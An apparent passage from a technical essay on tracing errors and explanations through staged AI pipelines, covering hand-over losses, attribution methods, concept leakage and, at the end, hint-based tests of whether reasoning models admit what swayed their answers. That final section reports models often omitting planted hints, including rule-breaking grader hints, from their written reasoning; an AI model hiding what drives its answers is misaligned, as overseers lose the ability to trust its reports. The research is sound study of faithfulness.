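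This gives a rule for repairing a loss once someone has located it. Predicting where a loss would occur proved harder. Before running two new chains, the researchers registered a rule for predicting losses based on whether the sender condensed the information and whether the receiver was free to reason. They expected problems when the receiver could only write down an expression, but not when it could reason step by step.

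One of the new chains contained two identical condensing hand-overs, the first followed by a restricted receiver and the second by a free one. The free receiver gained more from being given the original problem on all four models, including gemma-3-12B, where it gained 46.0 points and the restricted one gained 9.0. Four predictions were meant to decide between the rule and a simpler rival. Three went against the rule, and the fourth was void. Reading the instructions is evidently not enough to tell which stage lacks information. To find out, a builder has to give the original input to one stage at a time and measure what changes.

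The same team, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), also tested the effect of a mistake in the first call. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, they put a wrong value into that call's output on 120 GSM-Hard problems. With Qwen3-14B, one of their four models, the strict chain then solved 21% of the problems. Showing only the next call the problem raised that to 53% and used about 60 extra tokens per problem. Showing it to all three later calls raised the figure to 60%. Once these calls could see the problem, giving them every earlier output as well brought no detectable gain.

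They also added an inspector, an extra model call that reviews the chain's work. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that could see the problem than with one that couldn't, because an inspector that sees only a faulty message has nothing to check it against. On two models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no answers. On the other two, it cut the accuracy of a chain with no planted mistake by 13 and 19 points.

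How far this carries over to real services is uncertain. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the tax was smaller in all four comparisons on the one other task that *The Decomposition Tax* could measure cleanly. Even the full arm usually did worse than a single call. Bu and colleagues also note that no widely used framework for language-model agents limits an agent to the previous message by default.

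The CV service, by contrast, chains fixed models. Its scoring model accepts only a table of fields, so it always works under the strict condition, and using the scan would require a different model. The practical fix in such chains is to add a field.

### Losses before the model reads anything

The ordinary software that carries output from one stage to the next can also lose some of it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines a service in which a language model searches records of a computer's activity for the cause of a fault. In 720 runs, the surrounding software cut off 3,827 of 11,189 search results at a fixed length before they reached the model. Even the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the space available to the model.

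Shortening a result always removed the end of its text, and the fields always came in the same order, so the later fields were lost first. In the shortened results, one field reached the model 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7%. The second field held the evidence for any fault in a process that was already running when the recording began, and the service mostly missed those faults.

Elsewhere in the same service, separate calls investigated parts of the problem and were supposed to report to a final call. Of the 554 investigating calls, 98 reported nothing, and the final call could not distinguish a search that found nothing from a missing report. Sehgal and colleagues add that a log of the model's input cannot show what is missing from that input.

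These losses don't always change the answer. In a controlled test, the model named the right cause in all 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of 15 without it. But the cut raised the median number of searches from 53 to 68, because the model had to find the same fact another way. On a larger recording from a real deployment, where the missing fact couldn't be found another way, the model succeeded in none of 5 runs with the cut and 3 of 6 with complete results. Sehgal and colleagues consider it an open question how much of the service's overall error the cut explains.

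### Valid format and sufficient evidence

Most automatic checks at a hand-over test the output's format, such as whether it has the required fields and whether dates are written correctly. The CV with the unexplained gap would pass because its format is correct.

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested whether such checks notice when the evidence behind an output gets worse. The study took 60 cases from a US database of complaints about financial companies and prepared each in four versions: clean, compressed with loss of detail, with parts missing, and with conflicting information added. The model GLM-5.2 handled each version in three stages: it made a decision, audited it, and then dealt with any problem in an escalation stage. Of the 720 calls, 713 left usable records.

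The table shows the share of outputs in a valid format, and how many of those valid outputs also counted as successes.

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation | Valid outputs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | All |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | None |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | None |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | None |

The format scores went up when the evidence got worse, although the increases for missing parts were small enough to be due to chance. Anyone who checked only the format would have concluded that the service had improved. Rahman doesn't know the cause. Half of the clean outputs failed the format check, so the scores had room to rise, and a shorter case may be easier to fit into a form.

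The success column is weaker evidence than it looks. An output counted as a success if its format was valid and the model itself had marked it valid. No person checked those judgements. If the model marked thin evidence as thin, it may have been doing what a builder would want, but the output would still count as a failure. The fall to zero shows that the model treated the damaged cases differently, but it does not show how many of its decisions were wrong.

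The audit stage flagged the damage in all 141 valid outputs it produced on damaged evidence, but the escalation stage then recovered none of its 112 cases. This result too relies on the model's own coding, but it agrees with the result for the blind inspector. Rahman did not test an escalation stage that could retrieve more evidence or ask a person. The study used one model in one run, so it can't show how much the results would vary across models or runs.

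Reports from working systems suggest that the problem also occurs outside experiments. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) classified 150 incidents in services that combine several AI components. In 51% of them, the service kept producing wrong outputs while passing all its health checks. Such failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 22%, an output had a valid structure but the wrong meaning.

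In one incident, a search component compared questions with documents by turning both into lists of numbers. An update changed the model that encoded the documents but not the one that encoded the questions. The component still returned the usual number of documents, most likely irrelevant ones, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

Those percentages come from incidents that Paul and Nandy collected, 97 from public reports and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised reports supplied by a small number of organisations. Each incident had to have a documented cause and either an effect that users could see or an alert to the staff on call. This excluded omissions that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures may well be above 51%. The sample also can't show how often any service fails, because it contains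 no successful runs.

Paul and Nandy report an incident in which a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and then failed an equality test. Those are the same number in the standard number format of both languages, so something else must have happened. I would treat the causes given for individual incidents in the collection with some caution.

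### What a stage should state about omissions

A stage's stated basis includes the information it lacked, and these studies show why the model alone can't provide that. The extraction model may leave out parental leave if its instructions don't say that reasons for gaps matter. It also can't report the last page of a CV if the software dropped that page before the model received it.

Some of the information has to come from outside the model. The builder knows which fields a form contains, and can attach a standing note that the form doesn't record the reasons for gaps. The surrounding software can compare how much of a document went in with how much reached the model, and report any cut. The model can then add what it looked for and didn't find. An empty field should be marked "none on the page", "unreadable" or "never searched for", because each calls for a different response from the next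 stage.

A note alone would probably do little for that next stage. The gains in these experiments came from giving a stage the missing content, and flagging the damage recovered nothing in Rahman's test. The statement should therefore come with access to the original input, and the hand-over should keep any "may" or "possibly" in the source.

All of this is inferred from studies of accuracy, format and failure. None of them tested whether an explanation that lists omissions helps people, and Rahman says the experiment did not cover the faithfulness of explanations or users' reliance on them. For the CV with the gap, the explanation would only need to add a line saying that the form doesn't record reasons for gaps, next to a clipping of the page where the candidate gave hers.

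## Tracing the final result back to the original input

A clipping of the page helps a recruiter only if it shows the part that determined the result. Finding that part means tracing the final result back through every stage to the scan. Feature attribution does this for a single model, but a chain is harder to trace because each stage turns its input into a different kind of data, and different firms may own the stages.

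The methods below extend two ways of explaining a single model. Shapley values divide up the difference between two outputs, while local linear explanations estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output.

### Shapley values and local slopes

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a model, the players are the input features. The winnings are the difference between the output for this case and the output for a *baseline*, another case to compare it with. Suppose someone turns the baseline into the case one feature at a time and notes how far the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features have already changed, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

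φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S ranges over every group of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the output when the features in S have the case's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S change before feature i.

In an invented example, a scoring model gives a baseline candidate 50 points. Swapping in the applicant's experience alone lowers the score to 30, swapping in her degree alone raises it to 60, and swapping in both gives 35. Experience lowers the score by 20 if it changes first and by 25 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −22.5. The degree raises the score by 10 if it changes first and by 5 if it changes second, so its value is +7.5. The two values add up to −15, the difference between the baseline score of 50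 and the applicant's 35. The property that attributions add up to the whole difference is called *efficiency*.

How much credit each feature gets for a prediction depends on the baseline used for comparison. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) explain a model that predicts whether a person will die within 15 years. They first compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, and age and gender received much of the credit. When they compared him with other older men instead, gender received none, age mattered less and physical activity mattered more. A single baseline can also hide important features. If the baseline is an all-black image, the black parts of a picture get almost no credit because they match it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee therefore average the attributions over many baselines.

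LIME works differently. It makes many small changes to the input, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them, which *midr* (2025) describes as a local surrogate model. If the simple model is linear, the explanation is a set of slopes. For a model g at input z, these are the entries of the matrix W that minimises the average of

‖g(z + δu) − g(z) − Wᵀ(δu)‖²

where u is a random point within distance 1 of zero and δ sets the size of the neighbourhood. This follows the definition that Hopkins and colleagues use, with one correction. Their paper prints Wᵀu in place of Wᵀ(δu), which would make every slope shrink to zero along with δ, and the rest of their argument needs the version above.

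A Shapley value can explain why the applicant scored 15 points below the baseline, and a slope can estimate how one more year of experience would change her score.

### The cost of explaining the whole chain at once

The simplest way to explain the whole chain end to end is to treat it as one black box, change parts of the scan, and see how the recommendation changes.

This requires many runs, because exact Shapley values take 2^M evaluations for M features, according to *midr*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is always fast. Dividing a scanned CV into only 20 patches gives more than a million combinations (2²⁰). At 240 CVs a minute, the Alibaba service would need about three days to run them all for one candidate and one baseline.

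Methods such as KernelSHAP and IME try only a sample of the combinations. Chen, Lundberg and Lee point out that the estimates vary from run to run and may still require too much computation for a large chain. These methods also require access to every stage. Hopkins and colleagues add that a LIME explanation usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries, so if a firm pays a supplier for each call, its costs could rise by several orders of magnitude.

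### Passing the credit back one stage at a time

The *generalised rescale rule* of Chen, Lundberg and Lee avoids these repeated runs of the whole chain. It explains each stage separately and then joins the explanations:

1. Run the case and a baseline through the chain, and keep the intermediate outputs of both runs.
2. Attribute the difference between the two final results to the inputs of the last stage.
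3. Take an input that came from an earlier stage, and attribute the difference between its two values to that earlier stage's inputs.
4. Divide the credit from step 2 among those inputs in the same proportions.
5. Continue back to the original input, then repeat with other baselines and average the results.

Suppose an early stage combines inputs a and b into an intermediate score. That score is 0.5 higher for the case than for the baseline, and a accounts for 0.4 of the rise and b for 0.1. In the last stage, the score accounts for 0.3 of the change in the final result. Input a caused four fifths of the rise in the score, so it receives four fifths of 0.3:

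a: 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.24

b: 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.06

In general form, let fᵢ be stage i and zᵢ its output, with the superscripts *case* and *base* for the two runs. Let A(fᵢ) be a table of how much each input to stage i changed each of its outputs, and let ψᵢ be the credit that those inputs receive for the final result. For a chain of k stages, the rule is

ψₖ = A(fₖ)

ψᵢ = A(fᵢ) × [ ψᵢ₊₁ ⊘ (zᵢ^case − zᵢ^base) ]

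where ⊘ divides one list of numbers by another, entry by entry. The bracket is the credit per unit of change in each intermediate output. In the example it is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.24 again.

A 2021 preprint of the same paper proves that the rule preserves efficiency at every stage. If the entries in A(fᵢ) add up to the change in that stage's output, multiplying them by the credit per unit gives values that add up to exactly the credit the stage received. A builder can therefore see how much each intermediate output contributed at any stage, and these contributions add up to the difference between the two final results.

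When an intermediate output is the same in both runs, the rule gives the inputs behind it no credit, to avoid dividing by zero. This can hide two large effects that cancel, such as +0.4 from a and −0.4 from b. Averaging over many baselines makes an exact tie less of a problem, but ties will still be common if the output is a whole number, such as years of experience.

Apart from such ties, the rule gives exact Shapley values when every stage is linear. In other chains it is an approximation, and Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that it is biased. For example, suppose one stage adds 2 points for experience and 1 for a degree, and the next invites anyone with at least 2 points. The baseline candidate has neither, and the applicant has both. The exact Shapley values give experience all the credit for the invitation, because the degree never changes whether the applicant is invited. The rescale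 rule gives the degree a third of the credit, because the degree supplied a third of the points.

If a single model had done both steps, an exact method would have given the degree an attribution of zero. An explanation can therefore depend on where the builder drew the boundary between two stages, even when that choice doesn't change any applicant's result. The paper lists a more general version of this limitation, which is that the rule doesn't guarantee the same attributions for two models that always produce the same outputs.

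The rule also works only if each stage passes numbers to the next. The paper's methods for single stages cover linear models, neural networks and models built from decision trees. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) applies a similar idea in finance. It computes SHAP attributions for a model that allocates money, then uses the chain rule from calculus to carry them through the calculation of the portfolio's performance. This works because that calculation is differentiable.

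The first stage of the CV service outputs text, so the difference between "1 year" and "6 years" has no numerical size until the extraction model fills in the fields. The rule could carry credit from the score back to the fields, but another method would have to connect the fields to the page. If the service keeps the page coordinates of each piece of text, as the Alibaba service does, a lookup would be enough to make that connection.

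### Tests of the rule, with models held by different firms

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested the attributions by *ablation*. They set the features with the highest attributions to baseline values and measured how much the output changed. A better attribution method should pick the features that change it most.

In one test, a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits, and a model built from decision trees used those features to decide whether the digit was a zero. When the researchers removed the top 10% of pixels, the rescale rule did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. It was roughly ten times faster than any of the other three methods.

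The test closest to a commercial chain used data on people who had applied to borrow against their homes. The researchers trained one model to produce a fraud score and another to produce a credit score. A third model, representing the bank's, combined both scores with further data to predict whether the applicant would repay. Explaining only the bank's model showed that the two scores mattered a great deal, but an applicant would learn very little from that. Tracing each score's contribution back to its inputs showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had missed a payment.

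The bank divides the final difference among its own data and the two scores, then sends each score's share to the company that produced that score. The company divides the share among its own input features and sends the numbers back, so no firm would have to reveal its model. In ablation tests on the top five of 22 features, this method was competitive with the best black-box methods, and it was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME.

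One research team built all three models, so the test shows that the arithmetic works but not whether real companies would cooperate. The companies would have to agree on the baselines, so each would need records on the same people. The bank could check that the supplier's numbers add up to the share the bank sent, but not whether the supplier divided that share correctly, because moving credit from one feature to another leaves the total unchanged.

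For high-stakes decisions, Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model simple enough to understand directly. They recommend their own rule mainly for debugging and finding patterns worth investigating. But they accept that neither alternative is feasible when several firms keep their models secret.

### When suppliers send explanations in place of access

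Hopkins and colleagues study the same problem with local slopes. Each supplier explains its own output in terms of the original input and passes the explanation to the next firm, which multiplies it by the slopes of its own model. If one more year of experience raises the rating a supplier produces by 2 points, and each point raises the final score by 0.3, the extra year raises the final score by 0.6.

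Each slope is an estimate, and multiplying estimates compounds their errors. If both slopes in that example are 10% too high, the product is 21% too high. Hopkins and colleagues show that these errors matter even when every stage copies its input. The true explanation then gives all features equal weight, but small random errors in each supplier's slopes gradually make some features look more important than others.

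Their theorem puts a limit on the error for a chain of d stages, each with one supplier. Error here means the expected squared distance between the combined explanation and the true end-to-end explanation:

final error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × (error at the first stage) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

The proof gives C₃ = C₁ + mσ², where C₁ is an upper bound on the squared steepness of any stage, m is a dimension of the table of slopes, and σ² is the variance of the errors in the estimated slopes. The constant C₄ is mσ² multiplied by an upper bound on the squared size of the suppliers' true explanations.

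The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The stages are smooth, and the neighbourhood used to estimate the slopes is very small.
- The errors average zero, all have the same variance, and are independent of each other and of everything upstream.
- The steepness of each stage and the size of each true explanation stay below fixed limits.

The bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if C₃ is greater than one, although Hopkins and colleagues describe the growth in error as exponential. The table shows the two multipliers in the formula for three values of C₃.

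| C₃ | First-stage error × (4 stages) | C₄ × (4 stages) | First-stage error × (8 stages) | C₄ × (8 stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 2.44 | 0.21 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 3.38 | 4.75 | 17.09 | 32.17 |

With C₃ at 0.8, the first stage's error fades and the added error never exceeds five times C₄, however long the chain.

A constant below one doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. If each stage dampens changes, the true combined slope also shrinks along the chain, so an error can get smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the true slope. Suppose four stages each have one input, one output, a true slope of 0.5 and a typical error of 0.1, or 20%. C₃ is only 0.26, but the relative errors compound to √(1.04⁴ − 1), so the typical error in the combined slope is about 41% of its true value.

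The proof includes a special case that reaches the bound exactly, so no smaller bound would hold for every chain that meets the assumptions. Typical chains may not come close to it. The theorem also doesn't cover suppliers whose errors are all biased in the same direction, for instance because they use the same explanation software with the same default settings.

Some suppliers will send no explanation at all, but a customer can still test their services from outside. In *Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI Services*, Wang, Liu and Huang (2024) train a stand-in model for a closed image-recognition service, use it to find the parts of a picture that seem to matter, and send the service masked pictures to see how much its predictions change. They tried this on services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The method gives a customer some evidence about one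 supplier's model, but the highlighted regions come from the stand-in model.

### Features that a stage reads directly

Hopkins and colleagues let a stage receive the original input as well as the outputs of the stages that feed it, but their printed rule for combining explanations doesn't fully account for this. The rule adds up the contributions that arrive through those earlier stages, with no separate term for the original input that the stage receives directly.

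Suppose the final score is 0.3 × s + 0.2 × a, where s is a supplier's rating and a is a field from the application form. The supplier also uses a, and s = 0.8 × a. The full slope for a has two parts:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.44

Counting only the route through the supplier gives 0.24, and it would give zero for a field that no supplier uses, however much the last stage relied on that field. Adding the missing term fixes this. Equivalently, the original input can be treated as another supplier that passes everything on unchanged. The same fix works for the rescale rule.

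The omission doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof treats each stage as a function of only the previous stage's output. But it could matter for the simulations, where every model reads the original input.

### How far the joined explanations drift

In the simulations, Hopkins and colleagues compared two LIME explanations of the same result, one made by querying the whole system directly and the other by combining the explanations of the separate models. They arranged small neural networks in a tree, so that each model received the outputs of several suppliers, which had suppliers of their own. They varied the depth of the tree and the number of suppliers per model. The inputs were invented cases with 12 features each. They ran 50 trials of each arrangement and explained 100 cases per trial.

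The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the tree became deeper or wider. The squared difference between them also grew, both at the median and in the worst tenth of cases. In the best tenth it seemed to fall slightly, though the differences there were very small.

They also measured *recourse error*, the extra effort that a misdirected person must make. It is the distance a rejected candidate would have to move in the direction given by the joined explanation before the decision changed, minus the distance required when following the end-to-end explanation. If the boundary between rejection and acceptance is roughly flat and the end-to-end explanation points straight at it, being 30 degrees off adds about 15% to the distance, and being 60 degrees off doubles it. In the simulations, the route given by the joined explanation was consistently longer, and recourse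 error increased with both depth and width.

These trends match the theory, but their size is weak evidence of what would happen in real services. Hopkins and colleagues used 50 or 100 samples per explanation, fewer than the hundreds or thousands they describe as common, so their slopes were probably noisier than usual. The end-to-end explanation they compared against was also a LIME estimate, with its own errors. If the code followed the joining rule as printed, part of the gap came from the missing term for directly read features, and better estimates would not remove that part.

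The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to the bank example. For decision trees and linear models, software can compute a single stage's Shapley values exactly for a given baseline, so there is no sampling error to multiply, though the rescale rule's bias remains. When a chain does join estimated slopes, Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a law requiring explanations would have to limit the chain's size or demand greater accuracy from suppliers as the chain grows.

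### Explaining only the last stage

Explaining only the last stage avoids all these difficulties, but it can miss the influence of some original inputs. *Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one model predicts obesity from a patient's genes, environment, physical activity and eating habits. A second model uses that prediction and the same four features to predict psoriasis, a skin disease. The obesity prediction may carry so much of the information about activity and eating habits that these two features receive zero credit in the psoriasis model. A doctor could then conclude that psoriasis depends only on things the patient can't change.

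Their method keeps each feature's direct contribution separate from its indirect contribution through earlier predictions. It divides the credit for the obesity prediction among the features in proportion to how much each contributed to that prediction. By default, the proportions ignore whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, but users can keep the signs. An explanation for the rejected candidate would need the signs, because she wants to know what counted against her.

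In *Huggingface speech to sentiment with explanations pipeline*, an example from the software company Seldon's documentation, a speech-recognition model transcribes a recording and a second model labels the transcript positive or negative. An explainer, attached only to the second model, looks for words that are enough to keep the label the same when the other words change. For the transcript "Cambridge is a great place", the label is positive and the explanation is the word "great".

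The configuration connects the explainer to a shorter chain that contains the sentiment model and a step that reformats its output, but not the speech model. The explanation would therefore be the same whether the speaker said "great" or the recogniser wrongly transcribed "grey" as "great".

Starting from the transcript is reasonable because swapping words in a text is much easier than swapping them in a recording. Seldon allows an explainer to cover either one model or a chain of them, so the builder decides how far back the explanation goes. In this example, the service also returns the transcript, so a speaker who reads it could notice the mistake. Someone who sees only the label and the word "great" cannot tell that the explanation starts from the transcript rather than the recording.

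### The right line on the page, read wrongly

A perfect attribution for the misread CV would lead to the experience line, but you couldn't detect the mistake from its numbers. A second applicant who really has one year of experience, and whose other fields are identical, would get the same score and the same attributions, including the same negative number for the experience line. The two cases differ only in the text of the CVs, which the attribution doesn't include.

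An experiment by Chen, Lundberg and Lee shows how attribution can help reveal a bad input. They took a model that predicts deaths from health-survey data and changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in some of the test data. The change was hard to spot because attributions for the model's predictions looked much the same. They then used the rescale rule to explain the model's error, which is the difference between each prediction and the actual outcome. Weight now stood out as a cause of wrong predictions among people who had died. The change remained hard to see among survivors, because the inflated weights made the model more confident in the right answer.

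This requires known outcomes. A builder who has the correct results for past applications could use it to find fields that often cause errors, but a recruiter with a new application has no correct result to compare the score with.

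## Whether the basis a stage shows is the basis it used

Feature attributions come from someone outside a stage who changes its input or works through its arithmetic. A stage can also show its own support by passing on an output that people can read, writing a reason for its answer, or citing a source. The result may have depended on something else, even though all of these look like evidence.

One test is to change the basis a stage shows, keep everything else the same, and run the later stages again. If "Experience: 1" is the basis of a low score, setting it to 11 should raise the score. The reverse test keeps the displayed basis the same and changes something it doesn't mention. If the result changes, the display left out part of the basis.

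### Outputs that people can read

An early medical example is the retinal system that De Fauw and colleagues at Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google's DeepMind described in 2018. According to *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, one network marks signs of disease on a scan of the eye. A second network uses the result to give a diagnosis and recommend one of four levels of referral, from observation to urgent. The system covered more than 50 conditions and reportedly matched or exceeded clinical experts.

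A doctor who doubts a referral can look at the first network's marks on the scan to see whether it missed something. The marks are the real basis for the diagnosis only if the diagnosis depends on them and on nothing else in the scan. One test would be to erase a marked area and check whether the diagnosis that rests on it disappears.

A *concept bottleneck model* does something similar with named facts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tried the design on knee x-rays, to grade arthritis, and on photographs of birds, to name the species. For the birds, the first part of the model predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, called concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part predicts the species from those concepts. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct it and get a new prediction. Researchers call this correction an *intervention*, and it also tests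 whether the second part uses the concept.

Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, go further and extract a logical rule from each network. In a cascade, one network turns the original facts into broader concepts, the next turns those into a result, and each comes with a rule about its own inputs. Suppose one stage of a hiring service has the rule "experienced if five years or a senior title" and the next has "invite if experienced and qualified". Substituting the first rule into the second gives a rule for the whole chain:

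invite if (five years or a senior title) and qualified

The rules are much easier to read than a list of attributions, but they treat each concept as true or false, usually with a cut-off at 0.5, while the networks exchange scores between 0 and 1. With that cut-off, a rule treats applicants who score 0.51 and 0.99 for "experienced" the same, but the next network receives the different scores and can treat the applicants differently.

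### What scores carry beyond their labels

*Leakage* occurs when the scores a stage passes on contain more information than their labels suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained one network to give two scores, the probability that a picture shows a 4 and the probability that it shows a 5. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores.

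The pictures included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no". The second network should have done no better than a coin toss, but it was right 69% of the time. A score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so small differences between the scores carried information about what the picture looked like. Someone reading the display would see "not a 4, not a 5" for every picture and not know how the second network told them apart.

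Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the first network before they introduced the odd-or-even task. Leakage can therefore arise even between the separately trained models of a staged service.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. In another of their tests, the right answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. Performance was measured by AUC, which shows how well a score separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Even with the true values of the two labelled facts, the best possible AUC is 0.875. A model whose two parts were trained together reached 0.999 using only its scores for those two facts, so the scores must also have contained information about the third.

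Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how this could affect cancer patients. A model might recommend treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. During training, the model may encode that information in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would also overwrite the hidden information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

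### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy scores don't detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that identified every concept and every final label correctly on a set of computer-generated shapes. When they replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

The concept scores were already right when rounded to yes or no, so the replacement could change only the fractions. The second model must have been using those fractions to make its decisions. Training had put little weight on concept accuracy, so the scores could carry other information.

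Parisini and colleagues measure the leakage of task information through concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true value and y the final label. As before, I is how much one quantity reveals about another, and H is uncertainty. If y has one bit of uncertainty, the true value reveals 0.1 bits about it and the score reveals 0.4, then the leakage is 0.3. A second measure does the same for information that one concept's score carries about another concept.

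This task leakage correlated with the accuracy lost when true values replaced the scores, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. These quantities are difficult to estimate, though. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure and finds that its stability depends on the type of model used to estimate it.

A simpler check from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares two classifiers trained on the concepts least related to the task, one using their predicted scores and the other their true values. If the first does much better, the predicted scores contain information beyond the concepts themselves. The paper's example is a model that sorts people by sex and whose "young" score encodes the name of a basketball team.

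A low leakage score can also be misleading, because a design that ignores its concepts can get one. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), three of four designs had task-leakage scores between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth, which predicts the label from the image and doesn't use its concepts, scored 0.002. Each design was trained only once, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact scores. The leakage measure has to be paired with an intervention, which would show that changing the fourth design's concepts has no effect.

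### Remedies, and corrections that make things worse

The most direct remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no". Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that did this and whose two parts were trained separately. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about the input than one would expect, so the remedy isn't complete. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty on how much the concepts reveal about the input, and reports much less leakage and higher accuracy on three image benchmarks.

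Removing leakage can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gave models only 22 bird attributes. One with very little leakage named the species correctly 47.6% of the time. Another, which also had 500 unlabelled numbers to carry information from the photograph, reached 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that few people would accept the less accurate model to get a purer explanation, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

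He trained the second model to predict well when it received the true concepts. Afterwards, an average of 4.3 of the five inputs that mattered most for each species matched those in the low-leakage model, compared with 2.0 without that training. This is good evidence that the labelled concepts kept their influence. However, a display of 22 attributes omits the 500 numbers, so an accurate display would also state that the model used information outside the list.

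His training method considers what happens when someone corrects every concept, but in practice a user will correct one or two and leave the rest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested partial correction on bird data, using 80 lists of 50 attributes. For each model they tried 512 random orders of correction and tracked the average loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

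With ordinary training, replacing all 50 predicted attributes with the true ones increased the loss by 0.0198 on average, so correct information made the predictions worse. With Espinosa Zarlenga's method, the loss decreased by 0.0019 instead. But in 91.2% of the orders in which the attributes were corrected, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that a partial correction can create a combination the second part of the model did not encounter in training. If the model has the wrong colour for both a bird's wings and its back, correcting only the wings produces a description of a bird that may not exist. The unlabelled numbers also stay unchanged, and the second part may have learned to use them together with the mistaken attributes.

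The proposed remedy adds a penalty during training whenever one more correction increases the loss. With this penalty, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. An order counts as harmful if it increases the loss by any amount, so about half of the orders still pass through a worse state, but the damage is usually tiny.

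They also prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm when the model that receives them responds poorly, even if the leaked information comes as close as one likes to meeting the two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga set for harmless leakage. He had already written that no property of the concept scores alone could guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on that model.

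### Written reasons and unmentioned hints

Language models can explain themselves in words. Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps, before they answer. To test whether the steps mention what decided the answer, researchers plant a hint and look for it in the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer.
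2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the new reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The researchers changed nothing except to add the hint, so the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the answer should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often reasoning models acknowledged five types of hint. In such tests, a sycophancy hint typically states that someone favours an answer, a consistency hint appeals to an earlier answer, and a metadata hint places the answer in data attached to the question. Grader and unethical hints offer the answer in a way that breaks the rules. The language model Claude Sonnet and a separate automated pipeline each scored the reasoning.

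| Type of hint | Cases judged by Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

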